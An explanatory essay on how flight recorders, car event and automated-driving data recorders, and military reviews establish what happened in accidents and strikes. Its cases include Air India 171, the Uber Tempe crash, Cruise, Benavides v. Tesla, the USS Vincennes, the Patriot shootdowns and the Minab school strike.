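US law, for example, bars the NTSB from releasing any cockpit audio. Instead, a committee listens to the recording and writes a transcript, and its relevant parts become public at a hearing or with the factual reports. The committee usually includes representatives of the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, so parties with opposing interests can check one another. The FAA may not use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences.

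In a civil lawsuit, a judge can give a party access to the recording after reviewing it in private if a fair trial requires it, but must then limit its further use. Parties to a suit for damages cannot use the NTSB's findings on the cause as evidence, but they can use its staff's factual reports.

The main argument for these limits is that they let pilots speak candidly. A microphone records pilots while they fly, and safety depends on their speaking up, for instance when a junior pilot thinks the captain is flying too low. In the consultation on the FAA's rule, the Teamsters union and four individuals warned that crews would censor themselves if they feared their employers might misread a conversation, and that this could lead to accidents. The Independent Pilots Association, another union, said that some countries already use recordings to treat accidents as crimes, contrary to Annex 13.

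This is plausible, but the people predicting it have an interest in the outcome. The protection is also incomplete, because the recorder normally goes back to its owner after an inquiry, and the FAA has no authority over what an airline then does with the recording. If crews stay silent because they fear their employers, the US restrictions on the FAA and the NTSB address only part of the problem.

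Bereaved families have reason to object that the system shields people at fault. They may never hear the recording, and in a US damages suit they cannot use the official finding on the cause, which might be their best evidence. These limits benefit airlines and manufacturers as well as pilots.

But police and claimants can still build a case from other evidence, so this separation does not give anyone immunity. South Korean police did so after the Jeju crash, and on 25 August 2026 they referred seven transport ministry officials to prosecutors, ch-aviation reports. Police allege that the officials knew the antenna installation at Muan broke the rules but stated in briefing documents that it complied, conduct that no flight recorder could have captured.

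The same case shows that the protection depends on the investigators' independence. The Korea Times reported in January 2025 that the accident investigators worked under the transport ministry, so they had to examine an airport installation that their own ministry was publicly defending. Asking families to give up access to evidence is reasonable if they receive a trustworthy explanation in return, but it is much harder to defend if the investigators answer to a body that may be at fault.

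### Air India 171 and the fuel switches

The objection is also stronger when the recordings are almost the only evidence of what a person did. On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed 35 seconds after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people in the aircraft and on the ground. According to Aviation News Online's *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds*, the two engines' fuel switches went from "run" to "cut-off" one second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not.

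The preliminary report did not identify the speakers. Investigators can probably tell them apart, since each pilot has a separate channel, but knowing who spoke would not show whether what they said was true, because people can be mistaken about what they have just done, or lie about it.

At least four explanations are compatible with this evidence. A pilot could have moved the switches on purpose or by mistake. The switches could have slipped because their locks failed. An electrical or software fault could also have produced the recorded change, since the recorder detects the switches' position only through an electrical signal. The one-second gap is consistent with a person moving two switches in turn, but doesn't prove that someone did.

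Investigators have had to look elsewhere to choose between these explanations. The FAA warned in 2018 that the locks on such switches might disengage, and Fortune (2025) reports that Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections. However, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026), the Indian government said in July 2026 that investigators were still examining the thrust control module but had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism. That finding makes a failed lock less likely. According to a court filing reported in CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026), investigators had also commissioned or conducted a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind. The filing did not name the subject.

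Some critics think the trouble began before the switches moved. India's Safety Matters Foundation analysed images and concluded that the ram air turbine, a small emergency generator that drops into the airflow when power fails, had come out about 2.5 seconds before the switches moved, according to Airline Ratings' *The Air India 171 crash one year on*. If so, something else had already gone wrong. Chitra's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots also disputes the official reading, based on simulator tests. The image analysis depends on matching pictures to the recorder's clock within a couple of seconds, so an independent check of the timing would be more useful than another simulation.

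The final report missed the Indian ministry's deadline of 12 June 2026. On 18 November the government told the Supreme Court that the inquiry was close to its end, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The court was hearing a petition from the captain's father for a separate, independent inquiry. It had earlier decided to wait for the official findings before considering one, according to IANS's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026). As the petition shows, a partial record can cast suspicion on people who may have done nothing wrong and can no longer answer.

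A cockpit camera might have shown whether a hand moved the switches. According to the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the NTSB has asked for such cameras for years, but the FAA has not required them, citing concerns that include privacy, security and cost. Video of a hand on the switches would reduce the four explanations to two, a deliberate act or a mistake, but choosing between those would still require evidence about the person.

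### An "ethical black box" for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the machine sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that investigators would need the box to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. "Ethical" refers to the purpose of the box, which makes no moral judgements itself.

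In 2022, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard that applies the idea of a flight recorder to social robots, which interact with people. It covers near misses as well as accidents, which is sensible because aviation has lost many recordings after near misses. The draft is for discussion and does not require manufacturers to install a recorder.

Winfield and his colleagues also proposed testing the idea through staged accidents. In a scenario from *Robot Accident Investigation*, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home. Her care robot is wandering about and has failed to call for help. The harm comes partly from the robot's failure to act, so a log of its movements alone would be of little use.

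The Bristol exoskeleton exercise had a gap in its recorded data, a problem also found in real air accidents. But it could not test candour as a real accident does, because the volunteers were playing parts and none of them risked a job or a prison sentence by telling the truth.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on practical matters. Airliners are few and expensive, and crews and mechanics look after them. A voice recorder weighs about 4.5 kg, more than many small drones, and its $25,000 price would be far too much to add to a household robot. But most robots don't need a crash-proof recorder. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian will usually be intact afterwards, so ordinary memory would be enough. The cost of crash-proofing is a serious objection mainly for machines that are likely to be destroyed, such as attack drones.

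Aviation's rules on maintenance and custody are harder to copy. A US airline must be able to decode its recorder's data, and after a serious accident that ends the flight, it must remove the recorder and keep the data for at least 60 days. The owner of a home robot may not know that the robot has a log, let alone whether the log works. After an accident, the owner can restart the robot or throw it away, and in most places no specialist investigator will collect the data.

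A care robot's recorder would also raise different privacy concerns from a cockpit recorder. Pilots know about the microphone and accept it as part of their job, but a care robot would record the person it looks after, along with relatives and visitors who never agreed to it. Protecting these recordings only from employers and regulators would not be enough, because the family might want to keep them from the manufacturer.

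The aviation model therefore suits some robots much better than others. A hospital or warehouse with a fleet of robots can train staff, check the logs and lock a machine away after an accident, much as an airline can. Private homes have none of these arrangements, and an army that sends a one-way drone across a front line will rarely get it back. Cars fall in between. They have far too many crashes for each to get an Annex 13 inquiry, but they have registered owners and investigators can usually recover them.

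## What must cars record when software is driving?

After a crash involving a self-driving car, investigators need to know how the car moved and whether a person or the software was driving. Regulators have assigned each kind of record to a separate device.

The event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and airbag timing. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records whether the software or the human was driving and when control passed between them.

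Suppose a car drives into a stationary lorry on a motorway. Its EDR shows a steady 100 km/h, no pressure on the brake pedal and no turn of the steering wheel. A sleeping driver would produce that record, and so would software that failed to detect the lorry. The DSSAD may show that the software had been driving for 20 minutes and that, eight seconds before the impact, it had asked the driver to take over. But a basic DSSAD stores no speeds or forces, so it can't show how fast the car hit the lorry.

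Officials have hesitated over how far a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) should be used to settle blame. According to a UN framework document quoted in Doherty (2021), the data should help "establish the cause of any crash". The UN working party on automated vehicles later agreed on a narrower main purpose, to monitor safety and identify when the software was in control. Others could use the data to settle liability, but this was not the primary goal, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making.

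In practice, control and liability are hard to separate. Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that in Great Britain, if a record shows the software was driving, legal liability would fall on the company authorised to answer for it, not on the person in the driver's seat.

### What sets off an event data recorder

The US standard for event data recorders (EDRs) is 49 CFR Part 563, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2006. Manufacturers must meet it only if they choose to fit an EDR. Over 99% of vehicles already have one, according to a campaign group's comments in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026). Many other countries apply similar requirements, set out in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). Under that regulation, it must be impossible to switch the recorder off.

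An EDR constantly writes measurements to a temporary memory, where new readings replace old ones. If the car's speed changes by about 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag fires, the recorder copies the last few seconds into permanent memory. Braking alone cannot change the speed that quickly, because it would take about one and a half times the force of gravity, so the trigger generally means the car has been in a collision.

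Hitting a pedestrian usually slows a car too little to trigger its event data recorder (EDR). If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries the person along, the car slows by only 2 km/h. By this simplified calculation, the car would have to be travelling at about 200 km/h to trigger a recording. Chen and Hynd warn that collisions with pedestrians or cyclists may therefore leave no EDR record. Regulation 160 partly addresses this by requiring the recorder to save data when an external device that protects pedestrians activates, such as a bonnet that springs up. But the regulation does not require manufacturers to fit such a device.

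The 2021 version of Regulation 160 requires a car's event data recorder to store speed, steering, and accelerator and brake use twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. During the impact, the recorder stores the change in speed 100 times a second. It also stores whether cruise control, automatic emergency braking and several kinds of assisted steering were active, which gives some evidence of how far the driver or the software was controlling the car.

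The regulation leaves out sound, video, location, the driver's identity, and the date and time. Investigators can still roughly place the record in time, because the recorder counts how many times someone has started the car. If the count was 4,210 at the crash and 4,212 at the download, someone has started the car twice since the crash.

The event data recorder (EDR) must hold at least three events in permanent memory. New events can overwrite old ones, but the recorder locks the data after an airbag deployment. Regulation 160 leaves the question of who may read the data to national law. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else needs consent, a court order or another legal exception to access it.

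NHTSA's research found that recording five seconds before a crash is often too short to capture critical manoeuvres when cars crash at junctions or leave the road. In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the period from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres between readings at the old rate and less than 3 metres at the new one.

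The longer period would be particularly useful for automated cars. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, software that has asked the driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts stopping the car. A five-second record could therefore miss the request.

Manufacturers asked for more time to comply. They pointed out that the 20 seconds of data sit in temporary memory until the crash, so the recorder needs enough reserve power to save them if the crash cuts the main power. A similar weakness may be why investigators have no recording of the last minutes of Jeju Air flight 2216. A suppliers' association added that larger capacitors for reserve power could require new circuit boards and housings, and perhaps new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed minimal new software and a little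 extra memory.

In May 2026 NHTSA accepted the manufacturers' timetable. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped cars must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. The agency estimates that the delay will save the industry $36 million to $90 million in total. That is a small sum for an industry that sells some 15 million vehicles a year in the United States, so redesign schedules are a better argument for the delay than cost savings.

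### Recording who was driving

UN Regulation 157 applies to software that drives on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while the driver stays ready to take over. The software may start only if the car's Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which records data about automated driving, is working. If the DSSAD fails while the software is driving, the software must immediately prompt the driver to take over.

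The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) makes an entry when the software switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and some include a reason, such as the driver braking. The DSSAD also records when the event data recorder (EDR) is triggered, so investigators can work out when the EDR's undated measurements were taken.

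Under Regulation 157, national law sets how long the data must remain available. The recommended capacity is 2,500 entries, meant to cover six months of use, which is about 14 a day. In the United Kingdom, manufacturers must state how long they keep the data and explain how to download them, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

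China's own mandatory DSSAD standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers cars whose software does all the driving under at least some conditions. It requires them to record single entries for events such as a takeover request, and continuous data around a collision, including information about the driver and the car's surroundings.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for a broader draft regulation, number 185, which covers automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them object. A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted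 for self driving cars*.

The forum adopted the same rules under a second treaty, to which the United States belongs, but they would not bind American manufacturers until NHTSA wrote its own regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China told the UN working party that its national regulation on automated driving builds on the same draft and adds more detailed provisions.

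Under the new rules, a DSSAD would store much more than who or what was driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists time-stamped events, such as the software leaving the conditions it was designed for, and a series of data on the car's motion and sensors around the time of a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that an April 2026 correction to the draft made visual images mandatory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after.

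According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, people with permission must be able to retrieve the data, whether they are in the car or on a server, through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. Anyone in the driver's seat should be able to see on the car's display when the software switched on and off, although data protection rules may restrict the exact times.

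| Rule | What sets off a record | What it stores | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Part 563 | A sudden change of speed, or an airbag firing | Vehicle data for 5 seconds before the crash, and the impact | In force; 20 seconds from September 2028, in stages |
| UN Regulation 160 | The same, or a device that protects pedestrians | Much the same, plus the status of driver assistance | In force in countries that apply it |
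| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, failures, collisions | The event, its time and sometimes a reason | In force in countries that apply it |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Similar events | The events, plus a data series around a collision | In force since January 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Similar events | The events, plus motion, sensor data and images around a collision | Expected in force in January 2027 |

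Practical problems remain with deciding what should trigger a recording and protecting the data from fire. Manufacturers' associations argued in May 2026 that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries and buses, because the recorder would have to store data from many harmless stops over several months, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). Aircraft recorders have to survive a fire, but as of February the UN working group had not agreed on fire-resistant storage for cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

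### What the software perceived in Tempe

Neither an EDR nor a DSSAD of the Regulation 157 type stores what the software perceived or which options it weighed. The first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car shows how much an inquiry can miss without this information.

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The software was driving, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB could trace how the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg because Uber's development logs were far more detailed than any regulation required.

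| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as a stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Kept changing its prediction of her path |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Still did not predict a collision |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised the danger, but held back from braking |
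| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow down and sounded an alarm |

The log also showed why almost six seconds of detection did not help. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action so that false alarms would not cause violent braking.

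The minimum records would have shown none of this. The collision probably slowed the heavy Volvo by only 2 or 3 km/h, too little to trigger a standard EDR. A basic DSSAD would have shown that the software was driving and that Vasquez took the wheel at the last instant. An investigator with only those data might reasonably have concluded that the sensors missed a person who was hard to see on a dark road.

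The detailed log was less useful for deciding who should answer for the death. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. The operator, Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The log was good evidence of faulty design, but it did not show that any particular engineer or manager had committed a crime.

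*Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary specification from SAE International, warns that without a human driver the driving system "could be the only witness" to a collision. The images covered by the new UN rules would let investigators compare the scene with the software's behaviour. The UN working group has also agreed definitions for recording "detected objects", which is closer to what the NTSB had in Tempe. But the published summaries do not mention recording the alternatives the software considered, such as braking at once instead of steering around an obstacle.

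### The duty to report a crash

Recording rules do not require manufacturers to tell the authorities anything, so NHTSA issued a Standing General Order in June 2021 that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while a person supervises. It applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so software switching off just before the collision does not exempt a crash from reporting.

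The order does not require a car to store anything. Companies report only the crashes they know about, and a manufacturer whose cars send it detailed telemetry will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so a high number of reports may reflect good data collection more than bad driving. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years with fewer requirements, saying the changes would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

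Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had ample records of its worst crash but did not disclose them properly. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning.

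Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its employees played a video in meetings with officials, but a law firm that Cruise hired found that poor internet connections had interfered with the playback and that the employees had not pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had seen the video only up to the first stop, suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

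In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. These sums were small for a company backed by General Motors, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. Officials with a right to download the video themselves would not have depended on Cruise's account or its internet connection, but a better recorder would not have changed the outcome.

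### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit over a crash in Florida, Tesla told the other side that it could not find the crash data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

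Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and vehicle data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then turned to an independent hacker who specialises in Teslas. He recovered the deleted data from a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer, along with evidence that the package had reached Tesla. Tesla then found its own copy of the data.

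Tesla denied hiding anything. Its lawyer told the court that the company had honestly believed it did not have the data, and admitted that it had been clumsy. Large companies do lose track of files, and a server copy does not prove that anyone concealed it. But the plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's claim that it did not have the data only because someone had kept the damaged computer for years and they could pay an expert to read it.

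On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of that plus $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has said it will appeal, and an appeal court could still reduce or set aside the award.

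The DSSAD provisions of Regulation 157 would not have helped the family even if they had applied in Florida, because they do not cover systems that leave the driver responsible for driving. An EDR could show McGee's speed and his foot on the accelerator, which was the evidence that favoured Tesla. The plaintiffs needed the video and the Autopilot data to argue about what the software should have done. A separate legal doctrine, adverse inference, governs whether a court may hold missing data against the company that should have produced them.

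### Who owns the data and who can interpret them

The ownership rule in the Driver Privacy Act covers only data held in the EDR, but the most useful data in the Benavides case were in another computer and on the manufacturer's servers. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is broader. It gives users of connected products a right to the raw and lightly processed data those products generate, but it excludes conclusions that software derives from the data. A label such as "pedestrian" could arguably count as either lightly processed data or a derived conclusion.

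Manufacturers have several reasons to control access to detailed logs. The logs can reveal how their software works, and Tesla has opposed a Washington Post lawsuit over details withheld from its crash reports, arguing that competitors could use those details to assess its technology. Camera images also show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded, and a log of someone's driving can expose where they live and work. One anonymous comment to NHTSA asked for clear limits on third-party access for similar reasons.

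A technical group within the IEEE, an engineers' association, warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data. It proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys while guaranteeing access for the owner and anyone else with a legal right to it. The group also wanted NHTSA to make its DSSAD standard compulsory and keep the original 2027 deadline for longer recordings, but the agency's final rule did neither.

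Claimants object that one party to the dispute holds the evidence and often the only tools for reading it. They may not know which files to request, and an expert can cost more than they could recover in a small case, such as an insurance dispute over a bent door. Lawyers for Benavides and Angulo could justify the expense because the case involved a death and serious injuries.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish the data but a weak reason to withhold it in a lawsuit, because judges routinely let experts examine confidential material under orders that forbid them to share it. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the data from a stranger than from someone who was in the crash.

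Manufacturers have a stronger argument when they warn that outsiders may misread the data. An outsider could take "other" in Uber's log to mean that the software had failed to detect Herzberg, when it had detected an object but could not classify it. A publicly standardised interface would let outsiders extract the file, but it would not explain the label. US airlines already have to keep the documents needed to decode their flight recorder data, and a similar duty on carmakers would answer much of this objection.

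## How do armed forces review what a weapon did?

In war, the force that launched a weapon normally keeps whatever the weapon recorded. A carmaker may also hold the data from a crash, but a court or regulator can usually demand them. The force normally also chooses what kind of review to hold, and some kinds are not meant to establish fault.

### Four kinds of review

In an after-action review, the people who took part in a military operation compare what they planned with what happened, discuss why, and agree what to do differently next time. The US Army developed the practice for combat training in the 1970s. Participants rely mainly on their own memories, helped by any radio logs, video or tracking data the unit has. The piloted flights that followed the 2024 drone test near Bakhmut were much the same exercise.

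An after-action review works only if a sergeant can tell a captain that the plan was bad, so under Army guidance, leaders should not use the review to grade or punish anyone. Aviation similarly protects what pilots say in the cockpit. Unlike aviation investigators, who publish their findings, a military unit normally keeps its review internal.

Armed forces use civilian-harm assessments to find out whether an operation killed or injured civilians, and how many. US assessors generally accept that harm occurred if they judge it more likely than not. They use strike records, intelligence and aircraft video, and can consider reports from journalists, relief groups and survivors. If they find harm, the military may apologize or make an ex gratia payment, but the assessors do not decide whether anyone broke the law.

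In a command investigation, a commander appoints an officer to establish the facts of an incident and recommend what to do. The officer takes statements and collects documents. The commander can then retrain, reprimand or remove people, or pass the matter to criminal investigators, who look for evidence that a particular person committed an offence. If the case reaches an American court martial, prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

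| Review | What it asks | Main evidence | Who normally sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After-action review | What should we do differently? | Participants' memories, unit logs | The unit and its superiors |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Did we harm civilians? | Strike records, video, outside reports | Commanders; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Command investigation | What happened, and did anyone perform badly? | Sworn statements, documents, recorded data | The commander who ordered it; sometimes the public, with parts removed |
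| Criminal investigation | Did this person commit a crime? | Evidence that a court will admit | Prosecutors, and a court if there is a trial |

In Bovens's terms, an after-action review has no forum separate from the actors, and nobody faces consequences. A command investigation comes closer to accountability because the commander can question and punish people. But the commander may have approved the operation, and the people it harmed have no right to ask questions. A criminal trial is a proper forum for judging the accused person's conduct, but it may leave out everyone whose mistakes were not crimes.

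Aviation can keep learning from accidents separate from punishing people for them because police and claimants can build their own case. After a strike in enemy territory, there may be nobody outside the armed forces who can do that.

### The data tapes of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter.

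The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its radar tracks on tape. The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. Crew members remembered reports that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The tapes showed that it was inside a commercial air corridor, transmitting a civilian code, and that it climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. Data from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, matched the tapes.

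The investigators could also suggest why the crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14. One crew member had reported a military identification signal. He had probably left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, after the airliner had left.

Without the tapes, Fogarty's inquiry would have relied on testimony from several sailors who broadly agreed that the aircraft was diving, and it could easily have accepted their account.

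The tapes could not show why trained people believed that a climbing aircraft was descending. Fogarty's report attributed the mistake to stress and "scenario fulfillment", a tendency to fit information to an expected attack. Kristen Dotterway proposed a more mechanical explanation in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The airliner had briefly had two track numbers because two ships were following it. The system kept one number and reassigned the other to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received the American aircraft's altitude. The two explanations are compatible, and because the data had been recorded, an outsider could still test a new idea four years later.

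The inquiry did well on prevention. The Navy's reviewers recommended adding altitude to the large screens in front of the ship's commanders, which had not shown it. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. Compensation took until 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability, to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

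The Pentagon published an edited version of Fogarty's report within seven weeks. That version left out that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer at the time, acknowledged this publicly in 1992. The Navy must have known something as basic as the ship's position, so better recording would not have put it in the published report.

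### What investigators could reconstruct after the Patriot shootdowns

The crew of the Vincennes misread data from a computer that had tracked the aircraft correctly. In two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators instead believed incorrect classifications from the Patriot, a ground-based system that classifies what its radar detects and can fire missiles automatically. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

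A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado, from its flight path and speed, as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board found that the classification criteria were too broad for the threats in Iraq, that the crew's training had focused on generic threats, and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace.

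The board could not establish for certain why the Tornado failed to identify itself. Ground crew had checked its identification equipment before the flight, but the board found no evidence that the equipment answered any signal in the air. A power failure seemed the most likely cause, though the missile had destroyed much of the evidence.

A decision log from the Patriot would have accurately recorded that the software classified its target as a missile, but that classification was wrong. Investigators knew this because a British aircraft and its crew were missing. If the dead had been civilians on the enemy's side, the same log might have looked like evidence of a justified shot.

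Such a system may not keep a good log. In the 1991 Gulf War, US commanders decided not to attach portable data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders could shut the system down, according to a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Data from Israel revealed a timing error that grew the longer a Patriot ran. The Army wrote a correction, but it reached the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia a day after an Iraqi missile had killed 28 American soldiers there. The commanders' fear was reasonable, since a weapon that stops working can also get people killed, but the lack of recordings made it harder to find a fault that led to deaths.

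### Minab and the closed record

Good records may exist of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but outsiders can't see them. The strike killed about 120 children in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) relays press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

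The AI in question is mainly Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps military staff find and choose targets. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people would have been working on different targets at once. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

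US forces are publicly known to have used an AI-enabled targeting system in this campaign. It has not been publicly established whether the system proposed the school as a target, whether Claude processed anything about the school, or whether a person would have chosen differently without them. If a person approved the strike, as Amodei's general statement implies, the Minab strike was not carried out by an autonomous system like the Zaporizhzhia drone.

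The officials' three explanations could all be true, but each would mean questioning different people. If an old database entry listed the building as military, the software could have worked as intended, and the people to question are those who should have updated the entry. If somebody warned that the building was a school, it matters who received the warning. If over-reliance on AI contributed, the people to question are the staff who approved the target and the commanders who set the pace of work.

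Records that could distinguish between them probably exist, and would not have been destroyed with the weapon. Software that runs on servers usually logs what its users do, and several people handle a planned strike. An investigator would want the date of the last image of the building, the history of the building's database entry, the system's output, any warning, the name of the person who approved the strike, and how long that person spent on it.

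Amodei's answer also shows that a supplier may be unable to supply the missing records. Anthropic could describe the Russian drone developers' requests in detail because the developers had used its own service. A company whose model runs inside a military customer's classified network may see none of the conversations. Palantir's denial is also hard to assess, because a company could report "no evidence" after a thorough search or without searching at all.

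The Pentagon has some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Target files can expose informants and satellites, and an enemy could learn from them how to hide. These are better reasons for redacting a report than for withholding all of it, and the Vincennes inquiry also concerned a secret combat system during a conflict. Congress can press for the findings and the Pentagon's inspector general can examine the underlying records, but the families in Minab have no such power.

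### What the rules on new weapons require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The version in force in late September 2026 dated from January 2023, but it may change. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua summary of Washington Post reporting, President Trump signed a memorandum in June ordering an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September.

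The directive's 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials have to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some human-supervised defensive systems from this senior review, and Aegis and the Patriot fit that description fairly well.

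The directive calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel, meaning the military's own people, can audit and explain. This is the closest it comes to a duty to record, but it concerns the weapon's design and does not expressly require the weapon to store an account of each attack. A drone with no log could in principle comply, as long as its testing and design documents were in order.

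Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

An Article 36 review takes place before anyone uses the weapon, so it can establish what people knew about the weapon but not what happened in a strike. If reviewers noted that a drone's recogniser confused buses with lorries, a later investigator would have strong evidence that somebody could have prevented an attack on a bus. Additional Protocol I does not require states to publish their reviews, and they rarely do.

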